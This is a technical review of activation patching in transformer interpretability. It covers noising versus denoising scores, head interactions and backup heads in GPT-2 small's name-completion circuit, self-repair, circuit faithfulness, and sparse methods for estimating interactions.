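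L9H9 is the most important head in the model when measured by denoising, with an effect equal to more than 70% of the average logit difference, but it ranks only twelfth when measured by noising, with an effect of about 8%. L9H6 ranks second among the heads that help under denoising, but removing it from a clean run improves the answer, so the choice of test determines whether it appears to help or hurt.

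Both scores are correct, but they measure L9H9 in different runs. L9H9 adds a lot when nothing else supplies "Mary", but removing it changes the output little when later components, such as some backup heads, make up for most of the loss.

The effects also vary a great deal between prompts, which an average over 1,000 prompts hides. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average. The noising effect of L9H9 has a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice its average, so removing this head probably helps on a fair number of prompts.

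The circuit's three heads in the last layer interact only weakly, with values between +0.002 and +0.021, even though L11H10 has a large effect. This is probably because only one MLP layer and the final conversion to logits come after them, so little can respond differently in the two runs. The mover heads fit this explanation, since the two in layer 9 have much larger interactions than the one in layer 10. Treating heads as additive may therefore be reasonable at the end of the network but quite wrong a few layers earlier.

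### Heads that denoising misses

The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have denoising effects between −0.142 and +0.020, but noising effects between 0.059 and 1.082. All nine are among the top 26 heads by noising, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by denoising, where it ranks 19th.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads deal with repetition, and the corrupted sentence, about Alice, Bob and Charlie, has none. If a researcher runs the model on that sentence but gives one previous-token head its clean output, an induction head could use this output only if the same name appeared again later, and no name does.

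The duplicate-token heads need a further explanation, because their clean output already records the position of the first "John". Even if the inhibition heads pass this on, the mover heads can copy only names in the corrupted sentence. They may attend less to "Bob" and more to "Alice", but the scores of "Mary" and "John" hardly change, so neither does the logit difference, which compares only those two. In a clean run both names are present, so noising a duplicate-token head weakens the signal against "John", the mover heads attend to "John" more, and the logit difference falls.

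Noising can also miss some of these heads when a different corrupted input is used. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing them, the interactions largely disappeared. Noising then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which it had previously ranked second.

This result makes sense if "Mary" and "John" trade places throughout the sentence, because the repeated name then stays in the same position. Wang and colleagues had found that the induction and duplicate-token heads mostly pass on that position. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence that had a different repeated name in the same place, the logit difference dropped by less than 8% of the drop they got from patching the inhibition heads.

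Heimersheim and Nanda list several corrupted versions of this task and what each can reveal. Replacing the names but keeping the repetition shows where the model represents the names. Finding the heads that respond to repetition requires removing it. They recommend small changes for exploring what each component does, and changing all the names for finding and confirming every relevant component.

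### Agreement across tasks and models

To see how often the two tests disagree, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each score and calculated the rank correlation. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
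| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Names, all replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Names, all replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The researchers patched every head instead of estimating the effects from gradients, so approximation errors can't explain the disagreement. They conclude that the two rankings agree more closely when the two prompts are more alike. The best evidence is the pair of results for names in GPT-2 small, where only the corrupted input differs. In the subject-verb task, the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

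Counting changed words isn't enough to measure similarity, though. In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to give a later year. The corrupted version changes only two digits, from 32 to 01, yet the correlation is about as low as when all the names change. According to the curvature formula, the relevant measure is how far the change moves a component's output and its bypass, which nobody can judge from the text alone. Prompt wording also doesn't explain why the correlation falls so much in larger models on the same tasks.

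Rank correlation is a rough measure of interaction. It weights every head equally, so it can be low because many heads with effects near zero change places. This may be why the gender-bias task reaches only 0.603, although Vig and colleagues found nearly equal noising and denoising effects in their study of gender bias. The correlation can also be high when noising and denoising effects differ in size, as long as the heads stay in the same order. The low values for GPT-2 medium and XL therefore show that the direction of patching changes the ranking a great deal, but they don't show that interactions are larger in those models than in GPT-2 small.

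### Compiled test programs

Component effects can be much closer to additive in artificial networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interactions in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs they examined. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. An interaction can arise in these networks only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts.

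Researchers use such programs as benchmarks because they know the correct circuit in advance. But if a network has no interactions, noising and denoising give every component the same score, so testing on that network can't determine which direction leads to better circuits. A search method that relies on denoising could find the right circuit in all 99 programs and still miss L3H0 in GPT-2 small. Reporting results for the other 30 programs separately would make the benchmark more informative without extra computation.

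Researchers can also build interactions into a network deliberately. Chen and colleagues made a one-layer transformer with known AND, OR and ADDER gates and used it to confirm which gates each type of search recovers. This tests only the interactions the designers thought of. The name-completion circuit avoids this limitation because it comes from ordinary training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it the closest thing to a known correct answer in a realistic language model, although it is only one circuit in a small model from 2019.

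### Sorting connections into gates

Noising and denoising miss different structures, so comparing their results might show which structure is present. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in 2025. They search for a circuit by noising and again by denoising, and then label each connection between components:

- AND if only the noising search keeps it
- OR if only the denoising search keeps it
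- ADDER (SUM) if both searches keep it

They tested the labels on the name task in GPT-2 small. For each receiving component, they removed either one or two connections with the same label, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two AND connections changed the predictions about as much as removing one, as expected if losing any input disables the gate. Removing two ADDER connections changed them clearly more than removing one.

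Removing a single OR connection had little effect. This supports the labels less strongly than the result for AND connections does, because a connection counts as OR only if the noising search has already discarded it. The procedure did not guarantee the AND result.

The labels also matched the heads' known roles. AND connections into a component typically came from heads with different roles, and OR connections almost always came from heads with the same role.

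However, the labels also depend on how the researcher runs the two searches. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some additive connections will appear only in the larger circuit and be labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of connections. Even then, the proportions of the three types varied with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each, while a method that learns which connections to mask found mostly ADDER connections.

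Applying the same rule to whole heads shows how much information the labels leave out. If the two circuits are the top 26 heads by noising and the top 26 by denoising, L8H6 and L3H0 count as AND and L9H6 counts as OR, which seems reasonable. But L9H9 is in both circuits and counts as ADDER, despite its interaction of −2.281. L5H5 also counts as ADDER, although interaction makes up 98% of its noising effect.

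Some components may score zero in both clean and corrupted runs even though they contribute to the output. For example, suppose a network outputs 10 only when A and at least one of the duplicates B and C are on. In a clean run, switching off B changes nothing because C is still on. In a corrupted run, switching on B changes nothing because A is off. The same is true of C, so a procedure that relies on these scores would discard both duplicates.

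Dependence on context also affects searches that remove connections one after another, as ACDC does, because each test runs on a network that already lacks the connections removed earlier. If two connections duplicate each other, the search deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in Pythia models kept different connections, although the resulting circuits seemed to perform the same computation. They suggest that redundant routes make many single connections dispensable. Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied less between runs when the search combined noising and denoising.

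*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to study how circuits change when two larger language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, receive further training on a task. It also examines when two tasks compete for the same component. If one task needs the component only as one option in an OR, the tasks may not conflict, because that task can use another option. The paper therefore translates the labelled circuits into logical formulas and counts the conditions that can't all hold together.

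This calculation turns ADDER gates into ORs in one circuit and into ANDs in the other, so the additive category disappears. Any wrong labels also carry over into the count. The circuits changed considerably during training, especially in the attention layers, so labels from before training may not describe the model afterwards.

### One sign for several relations

Reporting the interaction as a number preserves more information than a label, but its sign doesn't show whether the relation is AND or OR. Under Heimersheim and Nanda's account of AND and OR, a positive interaction would suggest that a head depends on others. That fits L5H5, which has almost no effect in the corrupted run. It doesn't fit the negative mover head L10H7, which also has a positive interaction but lowers the logit difference in both runs, though by less in the clean run. L10H7 therefore has an effect whether or not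 the rest of the network receives the clean input.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction of each inhibition head with the nine heads that detect repetition. All 36 values were negative, and the largest in magnitude was −0.503, for L8H6 and L5H5. This is the AND pattern, which one would expect of heads that pass a signal from one to the next.

The cross-interactions of the inhibition heads with the two negative mover heads were all positive, up to +0.630 for L8H6 and L10H7. In the two-part networks, a positive value meant that the parts could replace each other, but these two heads have opposite effects. Removing L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and removing L10H7 alone raises it by 1.249. Removing both lowers it by about 0.6, although the two effects would nearly cancel if they were additive. This is because removing L10H7 raises the logit difference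 only half as much once L8H6 is gone. The inhibition heads may direct both kinds of mover head towards "Mary", which the ordinary mover heads then promote and the negative ones suppress.

Negative interactions also reflect different relations, since some backup heads have them without replacing the main mover heads. Because Wang and colleagues had already established what the heads do, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart. They warn that when a function is spread over many components, the interactions will mix several relations and be hard to interpret. In a model whose heads haven't been mapped this way, a large interaction shows only that a head's score depends on the rest of the network. To find out which components it depends on, a researcher has to remove particular ones together.

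## Do separate scores predict what happens when several components are removed?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed heads from GPT-2 small in groups, using the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. They replaced each removed head's output with its output on the paired three-name sentence. Removing all 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. The effects of noising each head separately sum to 5.66, about a fifth more than the effect of removing them together.

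That prediction looks fairly close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The 36 interactions between the inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition sum to about −3.5, while the eight between the inhibition heads and the negative mover heads sum to about +2.6. Removing a group that included only the first kind of pair could cause a far smaller loss than the separate scores suggest.

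### The circuit and the other heads

The prediction is worse for the network as a whole:

| Heads removed | Loss of logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The cross-interaction of the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.52 using the unrounded values. Removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit alone, both overall and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

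Replacing all 144 heads stops any information about the original names from reaching the end of the sentence. The model therefore completes it as it would the three-name version, with little preference between "Mary" and "John". When only the circuit is replaced, the other heads still process the original sentence and push the model towards "John", perhaps because "John" appears twice and the inhibition heads no longer counteract the repetition. Replacing the other heads as well then raises the logit difference by 1.08, whereas replacing them in the intact model lowers it by 1.44.

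The outside heads therefore help when the circuit is present and hurt when it is absent. Because their effect changes direction, no change of output scale could make the two groups' effects additive.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had seen the same pattern when they removed connections instead of heads. In both the name task and the greater-than task, removing every connection in the model had less impact than removing only those in the circuit when they replaced the connections' values with values from a similar sentence, but not when they set them to zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. However, removing the same number of connections from the rest of the model did less damage than removing the circuit, so the circuits were not arbitrary.

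### How researchers found the backup heads

Most types of head in the name-completion circuit have several copies. To check for any they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three main mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which surprised them. They then repeated path patching with those heads removed and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup mover heads.

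These eight heads behave in different ways in the intact model. Four resemble the main mover heads, two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend mostly to "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising effect again after removing the three main mover heads:

| Head | Attends mostly to | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the main mover heads |
|---|---|---|---|
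| L10H10 | "Mary" | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| L10H1 | "Mary" | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| L9H0 | "Mary" | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | "Mary" | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| L10H2 | Both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H9 | Both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| L9H7 | Second "John" | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| L11H2 | First "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H7 (negative mover) | "Mary" | −1.25 | +0.27 |

L10H2 behaves as a backup should, with an effect that becomes about six times as large when the main mover heads are removed. But the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble the main mover heads barely change. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect after the removal, not by how much that effect had grown. A head that already copied "Mary" before the removal could therefore qualify.

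The largest change is in L10H7, which is not a backup head. Its effect rises by 1.52, while the changes for the eight backup heads sum to 1.06. The model seems to keep much of its performance because L10H7, which normally lowers the score of "Mary", stops doing so.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also ranks heads by how much their effects grow when the main mover heads are missing. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking uses removals from the intact model. This is compatible with the small changes in the table, because a head whose effect grows only a little can still rank high if most other heads' effects do not grow at all.

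MLP layers can overlap in a similar way. In the greater-than task, removing MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and removing layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Removing layer 0 together with a later layer lowers the score by less than the sum, as one would expect if the later layers depend on layer 0's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns among four neighbouring layers, so raising or lowering all the separate scores would not correct them.

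### The hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

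They measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the predicted word. They also measured how much that score dropped when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the replacement should also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller in most layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effects of all later layers before and after each removal. Removing one attention layer sometimes caused another to contribute more. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

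The 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda attribute to backup components is therefore partly due to weaker suppression. The proportions changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the later layers' response came from MLP layers. The removed layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variation in that response.

These experiments used one type of prompt and removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

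self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each head's self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, so that the head was studied where it mattered.

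Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

### Redundancy, suppression and rescaling

Suppose a head directly adds 10 to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 3. At least two mechanisms could explain this. In one network, a backup component adds nothing until the head is removed, and then adds 7. In another, a later component always subtracts 70% of what the head adds.

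| | Redundancy | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact network | 10 | 3 |
| Loss from removing the head | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from removing the later component | 0 | −7 |
| Loss from removing both | 10 | 3 |
| Cross-interaction | +7 | +7 |

The cross-interaction is the same in both networks, so it can't distinguish redundancy from suppression. Removing the later component from the intact network does distinguish them, because the output stays the same under redundancy and rises under suppression.

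The difference affects how much credit the head should get. Under redundancy, its noising effect of 3 leaves out most of what it normally contributes. Under suppression, the intact network's output was only 3, so removing the head removes the entire combined contribution of the head and the suppressor. Calling this "repair" is misleading, because the other 7 units never reached the output.

The third mechanism is rescaling. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number, and everything else in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head with no later components to respond to it:

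change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even with no backup from other components.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues find that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The choice of output measure may explain part of the gap. Rescaling multiplies whatever the researcher records, so a 2% increase adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

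### Evidence for suppression and for backups

Rushing and Nanda found neurons that work like the suppressor in the example. In the last MLP layer of a small Pythia model, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair usually opposed the correct word before the removal and opposed it less afterwards. Different neurons did this on different prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a similar account of the negative mover heads in GPT-2 small. These heads attend to names that earlier heads have already copied, so when the main mover heads are removed, they attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less.

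Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general comes from such standing opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, while measuring later components.

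Of the 81 directions tested (single neurons or fixed combinations of them), 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal is lost would stay constant until some point and then rise. Of these 68, 52 moved against the signal and 16 moved with it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the values in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach in the name task also changed roughly in proportion to the signal, all moving against it.

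This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence against backups. If a component's contribution rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.31 as the signal fades, it never opposes the right answer, but Ahmad and colleagues would still call it a counterweight, like a true suppressor, because it moves against the signal. They also chose the directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsity, so 52 of 81 does not estimate how common counterweights are in the whole network.

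A model can contain both backup heads and suppressing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup heads responded more strongly as more heads were removed, while the initial suppression almost disappeared. Blocking only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads also made the suppressing heads oppose the answer less, but it did not make the backup heads contribute more.

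The backup heads in that model must therefore respond to something other than this direct input. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the weights suggest that the main mover heads affect the backup heads directly. According to *Copy Suppression*, the output of the main mover heads keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary", and removing that output lets them do so.

It is less clear why networks learn backups. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers treat the residual stream as a draft of the answer and correct whatever is still wrong with it. A later head that can do a task would then do it if an earlier head has not. They note in support that the backup heads of GPT-2 small copy names in some ordinary texts even when nothing has been removed. But they say that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, so the idea would cover only some tasks.

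### What this does to faithfulness

Faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, measures how much of a behaviour remains when a researcher removes everything outside the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the loss of behaviour in this test is the noising effect of the outside components as a group. This effect includes every cross-interaction among those components, but the test measures it only with the circuit intact.

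Their figures show how much the circuit's measured effect depends on the other heads. Changing every head from its corrupted to its clean value raises the logit difference by 3.68. Changing only the circuit's heads raises it by 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, or 61% of the total, but removing the circuit from the clean run lowers it by 4.75, or 129% of the total. Splitting the interaction evenly between the circuit and the other heads would credit the circuit with 95%.

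The result also depends on what replaces the removed heads. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit comes from using averages over many three-name sentences. Using a single three-name sentence for each replacement gives 61%.

A faithful circuit may also leave out parts that the network uses, such as a second circuit that does the same job in parallel. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They call this property completeness, a term also used for the unrelated property that contributions sum to a total.

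Removing random heads, or whole groups such as the name mover heads, from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences close. But a search that picked heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks components that matter when certain heads are removed.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative mover heads shows the weakness of faithfulness more clearly. Its performance differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. It therefore scored better on faithfulness, but it did much worse when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. A circuit can score well despite leaving out both heads that help and heads that hurt, because their effects cancel.

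Shi and colleagues found related problems in published circuits. They could delete about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the name circuit without reducing either circuit's faithfulness. As they deleted more from the name circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily. Two circuits from compiled programs passed all three of the study's strictest tests, but the name and greater-than circuits passed none.

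Rushing and Nanda worry less about the search for circuits than about exact scores, because finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head that loses 70% of its apparent effect may still stand out. This argument is reasonable when self-repair is partial, but it doesn't cover L9H6, a main mover head whose removal from the clean run improves the answer. A search may also misclassify heads near the cut-off.

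### States that the network never meets

Rushing and Nanda caution that removing components, as they do in their own experiments, can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Training does not select for sensible behavior in such states, so some of what looks like self-repair may be a side effect of the intervention. Rescaling is a clear example. Setting one head's output to zero shrank the stream on every token they examined, and in some cases removing a helpful head this way raised the right word's logit.

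The objection also applies to group removals that use values from real sentences. In the run without the circuit, 26 heads produce the outputs they would give for a sentence with three different names, while 118 respond to one with "Mary" and "John". These outputs are normal individually but not in combination. The outside heads, which hurt the model by 1.08 in that run, therefore do not have this effect when the model reads ordinary text.

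To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda recommend not replacing outputs with zero, holding the normalisation fixed, or patching single paths instead of whole components. Ahmad and colleagues kept the signal within its natural range when they fitted their lines, and later components responded even to partial changes, so the response is not confined to extreme interventions.

The most direct answer comes from unaltered networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream as models process about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger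 as it continued. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

Such networks already oppose their own earlier outputs in normal use, so removing a layer will also remove some of the opposition to it. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern does not explain the backup heads in the name task. How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Someone who plans to delete heads from a model wants to know how the damaged model will behave, so the unusual state is the right one to test.

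## Can the important interactions be found without testing every combination?

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. If each run removes one combination, a researcher can feasibly test every pair and triple on one prompt in a model this small. Testing every subset would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years at a million runs per second. To go much beyond pairs, researchers therefore have to assume that only a few interactions matter and that they can find them with far fewer runs.

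### Why pairs may not be enough

A three-part OR is easy to miss among many other heads. Suppose heads A, B and C are duplicates, any one of which can produce the full output of 10 alone, and the other 141 heads do nothing.

| Heads removed | Number of combinations | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Any one head | 144 | 0 |
| Any two heads | 10,296 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 10 |
| Any other three heads | 487,343 | 0 |

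After more than 10,000 runs, a researcher who tested only single heads and pairs would conclude that the output depends on none of the heads. Denoising would correct this mistake, as it does for any OR. But denoising also fails if the duplicates work only when three other heads, D, E and F, are all on. In that case, restoring any one, two or three heads has no effect. Noising reveals D, E and F, but neither method detects A, B or C in tests of single heads or pairs.

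Random removal does much better on the simple version. If a coin toss decides whether each head is on or off, A, B and C are all off in one run out of eight, so the output disappears in about 12 of 100 runs. Any other head has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being off in all 12, so the researcher can identify the three duplicates by checking which heads are off every time the output disappears. So few runs are enough because a run with half the heads off tests about 60,000 triples at once.

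### A sparse model of the output

In a real network many heads affect the output, so the researcher also needs a way to separate their effects. One way is to write the output as a sum with one term for every set of parts:

Y(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

Here S is the set of parts that are on, T runs over all possible sets of parts, and |S ∩ T| is the number of parts in T that are on. The coefficients F(T) are the main effects and interactions that Yates calculated for crops, each averaged over all states of the other factors, apart from a factor of 2 and sometimes a change of sign.

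With 2ⁿ coefficients for n parts, the formula fits any network exactly. The assumption is that almost all the coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets. In the example with three duplicates, the constant term is 8.75, the seven non-empty sets formed from A, B and C each have a coefficient of −1.25, and all other coefficients are zero. A's own coefficient means that A has an average effect of 2.5, because it changes the output by 10 in the quarter of contexts where B and C are both off. Random runs therefore reveal this effect, but noising A in the intact network does not, because B and C are still on.

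### Recovering the large terms

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, estimate these coefficients for the words or sentences that a language model reads. Their method hides parts of the input in chosen patterns, called masks, and works in four steps:

1. It draws eight random masks, combines them in all 256 possible ways, and runs the model on each combination. It does this three times with new random masks.
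2. From each group of 256 outputs, it calculates 256 sums. Every coefficient falls into exactly one sum of each group, so if few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
3. It repeats each group with certain parts switched to the opposite state. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set.
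4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in a sum, so the search continues until it finds no more.

Switching one part at a time in the third step would take 144 repeats for 144 heads. Kang and colleagues instead choose the switches with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. This takes about 36 repeats and can still identify a set when smaller coefficients change a few of the signs.

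The method needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs in total, where 5 is roughly the size of the largest set it can identify. For n = 144 heads, this is about 27,500 runs. Testing every pair would take fewer runs, but testing every set of up to five heads would take almost 500 million.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the model's real outputs with the predicted ones on 10,000 new random masks for each input. On long inputs, their predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that score each word or sentence separately. In one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

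In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) match this accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by also assuming that large interactions usually contain smaller ones that are also large. They checked this assumption on 20 examples from a film review task and 20 from an image caption task. When they dropped one member from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time.

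Their method uses ordinary random masks and fits decision trees to the results. A tree splits the runs by whether one part is on, then splits each half by another part, and so on. Each new tree corrects the earlier trees' remaining errors. The researchers then calculate the coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks. With between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, the predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model without interactions. For 144 heads, this would take about 2,100 to 8,300 runs, fewer than the number of pairs.

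Each split in the trees is the one that most improves the prediction immediately, so the trees can miss an interaction whose parts have no average effect of their own. Suppose the output is 10 when an odd number of A, B and C are on, and 0 otherwise. Over random masks, no single part or pair changes the average output, so no first split helps. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on such interactions. Removing any one part from the intact network would reveal the dependence, because the output would fall from 10 to 0. Random masks and single removals can each find interactions that the other misses, so a researcher has reason to use both.

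### A test on attention heads

Butler and colleagues also tried their method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three, with 96 heads in each group. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero and recorded the proportion of questions the model answered correctly.

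They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep. For all three groups of layers, the reduced models were more accurate on new questions than both models reduced with a linear method and the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in the later layers.

This is useful evidence that interactions between heads help to predict the result of removing many of them, but weaker evidence about which heads interact inside the network. Each question is scored as right or wrong, so additive effects on the logits can look like interactions in the score. Setting outputs to zero may add more apparent interactions.

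The experiment also could not detect interactions between distant layers. In GPT-2 small, the induction head L5H5 and the inhibition head L8H6 interact strongly, but no group of three neighbouring layers contains both. Testing all the heads together would avoid this problem, but for the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B it would take roughly 20,000 to 80,000 runs at the same rates, each over a whole set of questions.

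### Searching for the strongest paths

Liu and colleagues face a similar problem in searching for the strongest paths. Each path's contribution is a product of slopes, averaged over many steps between the baseline and the input. Standard methods can quickly find the largest product at a single step, but they don't apply to the average over many steps, because a path can be strong at one step and weak or negative at another.

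The search builds paths one neuron at a time, starting from the input. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper bound on the contribution of every path that begins this way. For each step separately, it multiplies the slopes so far by the largest product that any continuation could reach, and it then adds up the absolute values to get the bound. It always extends the unfinished path with the highest bound.

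Suppose the contributions of paths that begin with neuron P have an upper bound of 9, and those of paths that begin with neuron Q have an upper bound of 4. The search extends P first and finds two complete paths, with contributions of 6 and 3. It can report the path with 6 as the strongest without examining Q, because no path from Q can exceed 4. It has to examine Q before reporting the path with 3 as the second strongest, because a path from Q could still exceed 3.

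This search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network for handwritten digits. Keeping only the most important neurons in each layer is simpler but works much less well. In a three-layer network, Liu and colleagues had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted before the simpler method found all the strongest ones.

In that smaller network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output. Accounting for the same share took about 1% of the connections in a layer, or nearly 10% of the neurons. This supports the bet as far as the fraction of paths is concerned. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them could still be more than a million, too many for anyone to read through.

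The search always returns the strongest paths, but it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly. If the bounds are much higher than the real contributions, it may have to examine a large part of the network. It also needs a lot of memory. The 12-layer run needed up to 80 GB, and a single table of slopes between two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 TB, so Liu and colleagues can't yet search that model for single-neuron paths. They could use whole heads instead, but tight bounds are harder to calculate for units that contain many neurons.

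A complete list of strong paths does not show which ones depend on each other, because each path's contribution already includes a share of its interactions with other paths. A researcher can use the list to choose which paths to patch together, but still has to run those tests.

### Grouping heads by function

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to group heads by function and remove whole groups. The 26 heads of the name-completion circuit form about 67 million subsets, but their seven functional groups form only 128. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the three main mover heads together, but they already knew that all three copy names.

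For most models, nobody has this knowledge in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that automated methods, such as AI agents that investigate components, might find heads with similar functions in other models. They also think measured interactions can narrow the search for combinations but not eliminate it.

Grouping also hides how the components within a group combine. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 10 in SUM, AND and OR. In CANCEL, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher might discard the whole group.

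On the other hand, testing only one member of a group can miss an effect that the whole group shows. L11H2, the backup head that responds most to the loss of the three main mover heads, has a cross-interaction of +0.596 with them as a group. Its cross-interaction with the strongest of them alone, L9H9, is only +0.008, which is within the margin of error of zero. Testing only that pair would suggest that L11H2 does not interact with the mover heads.

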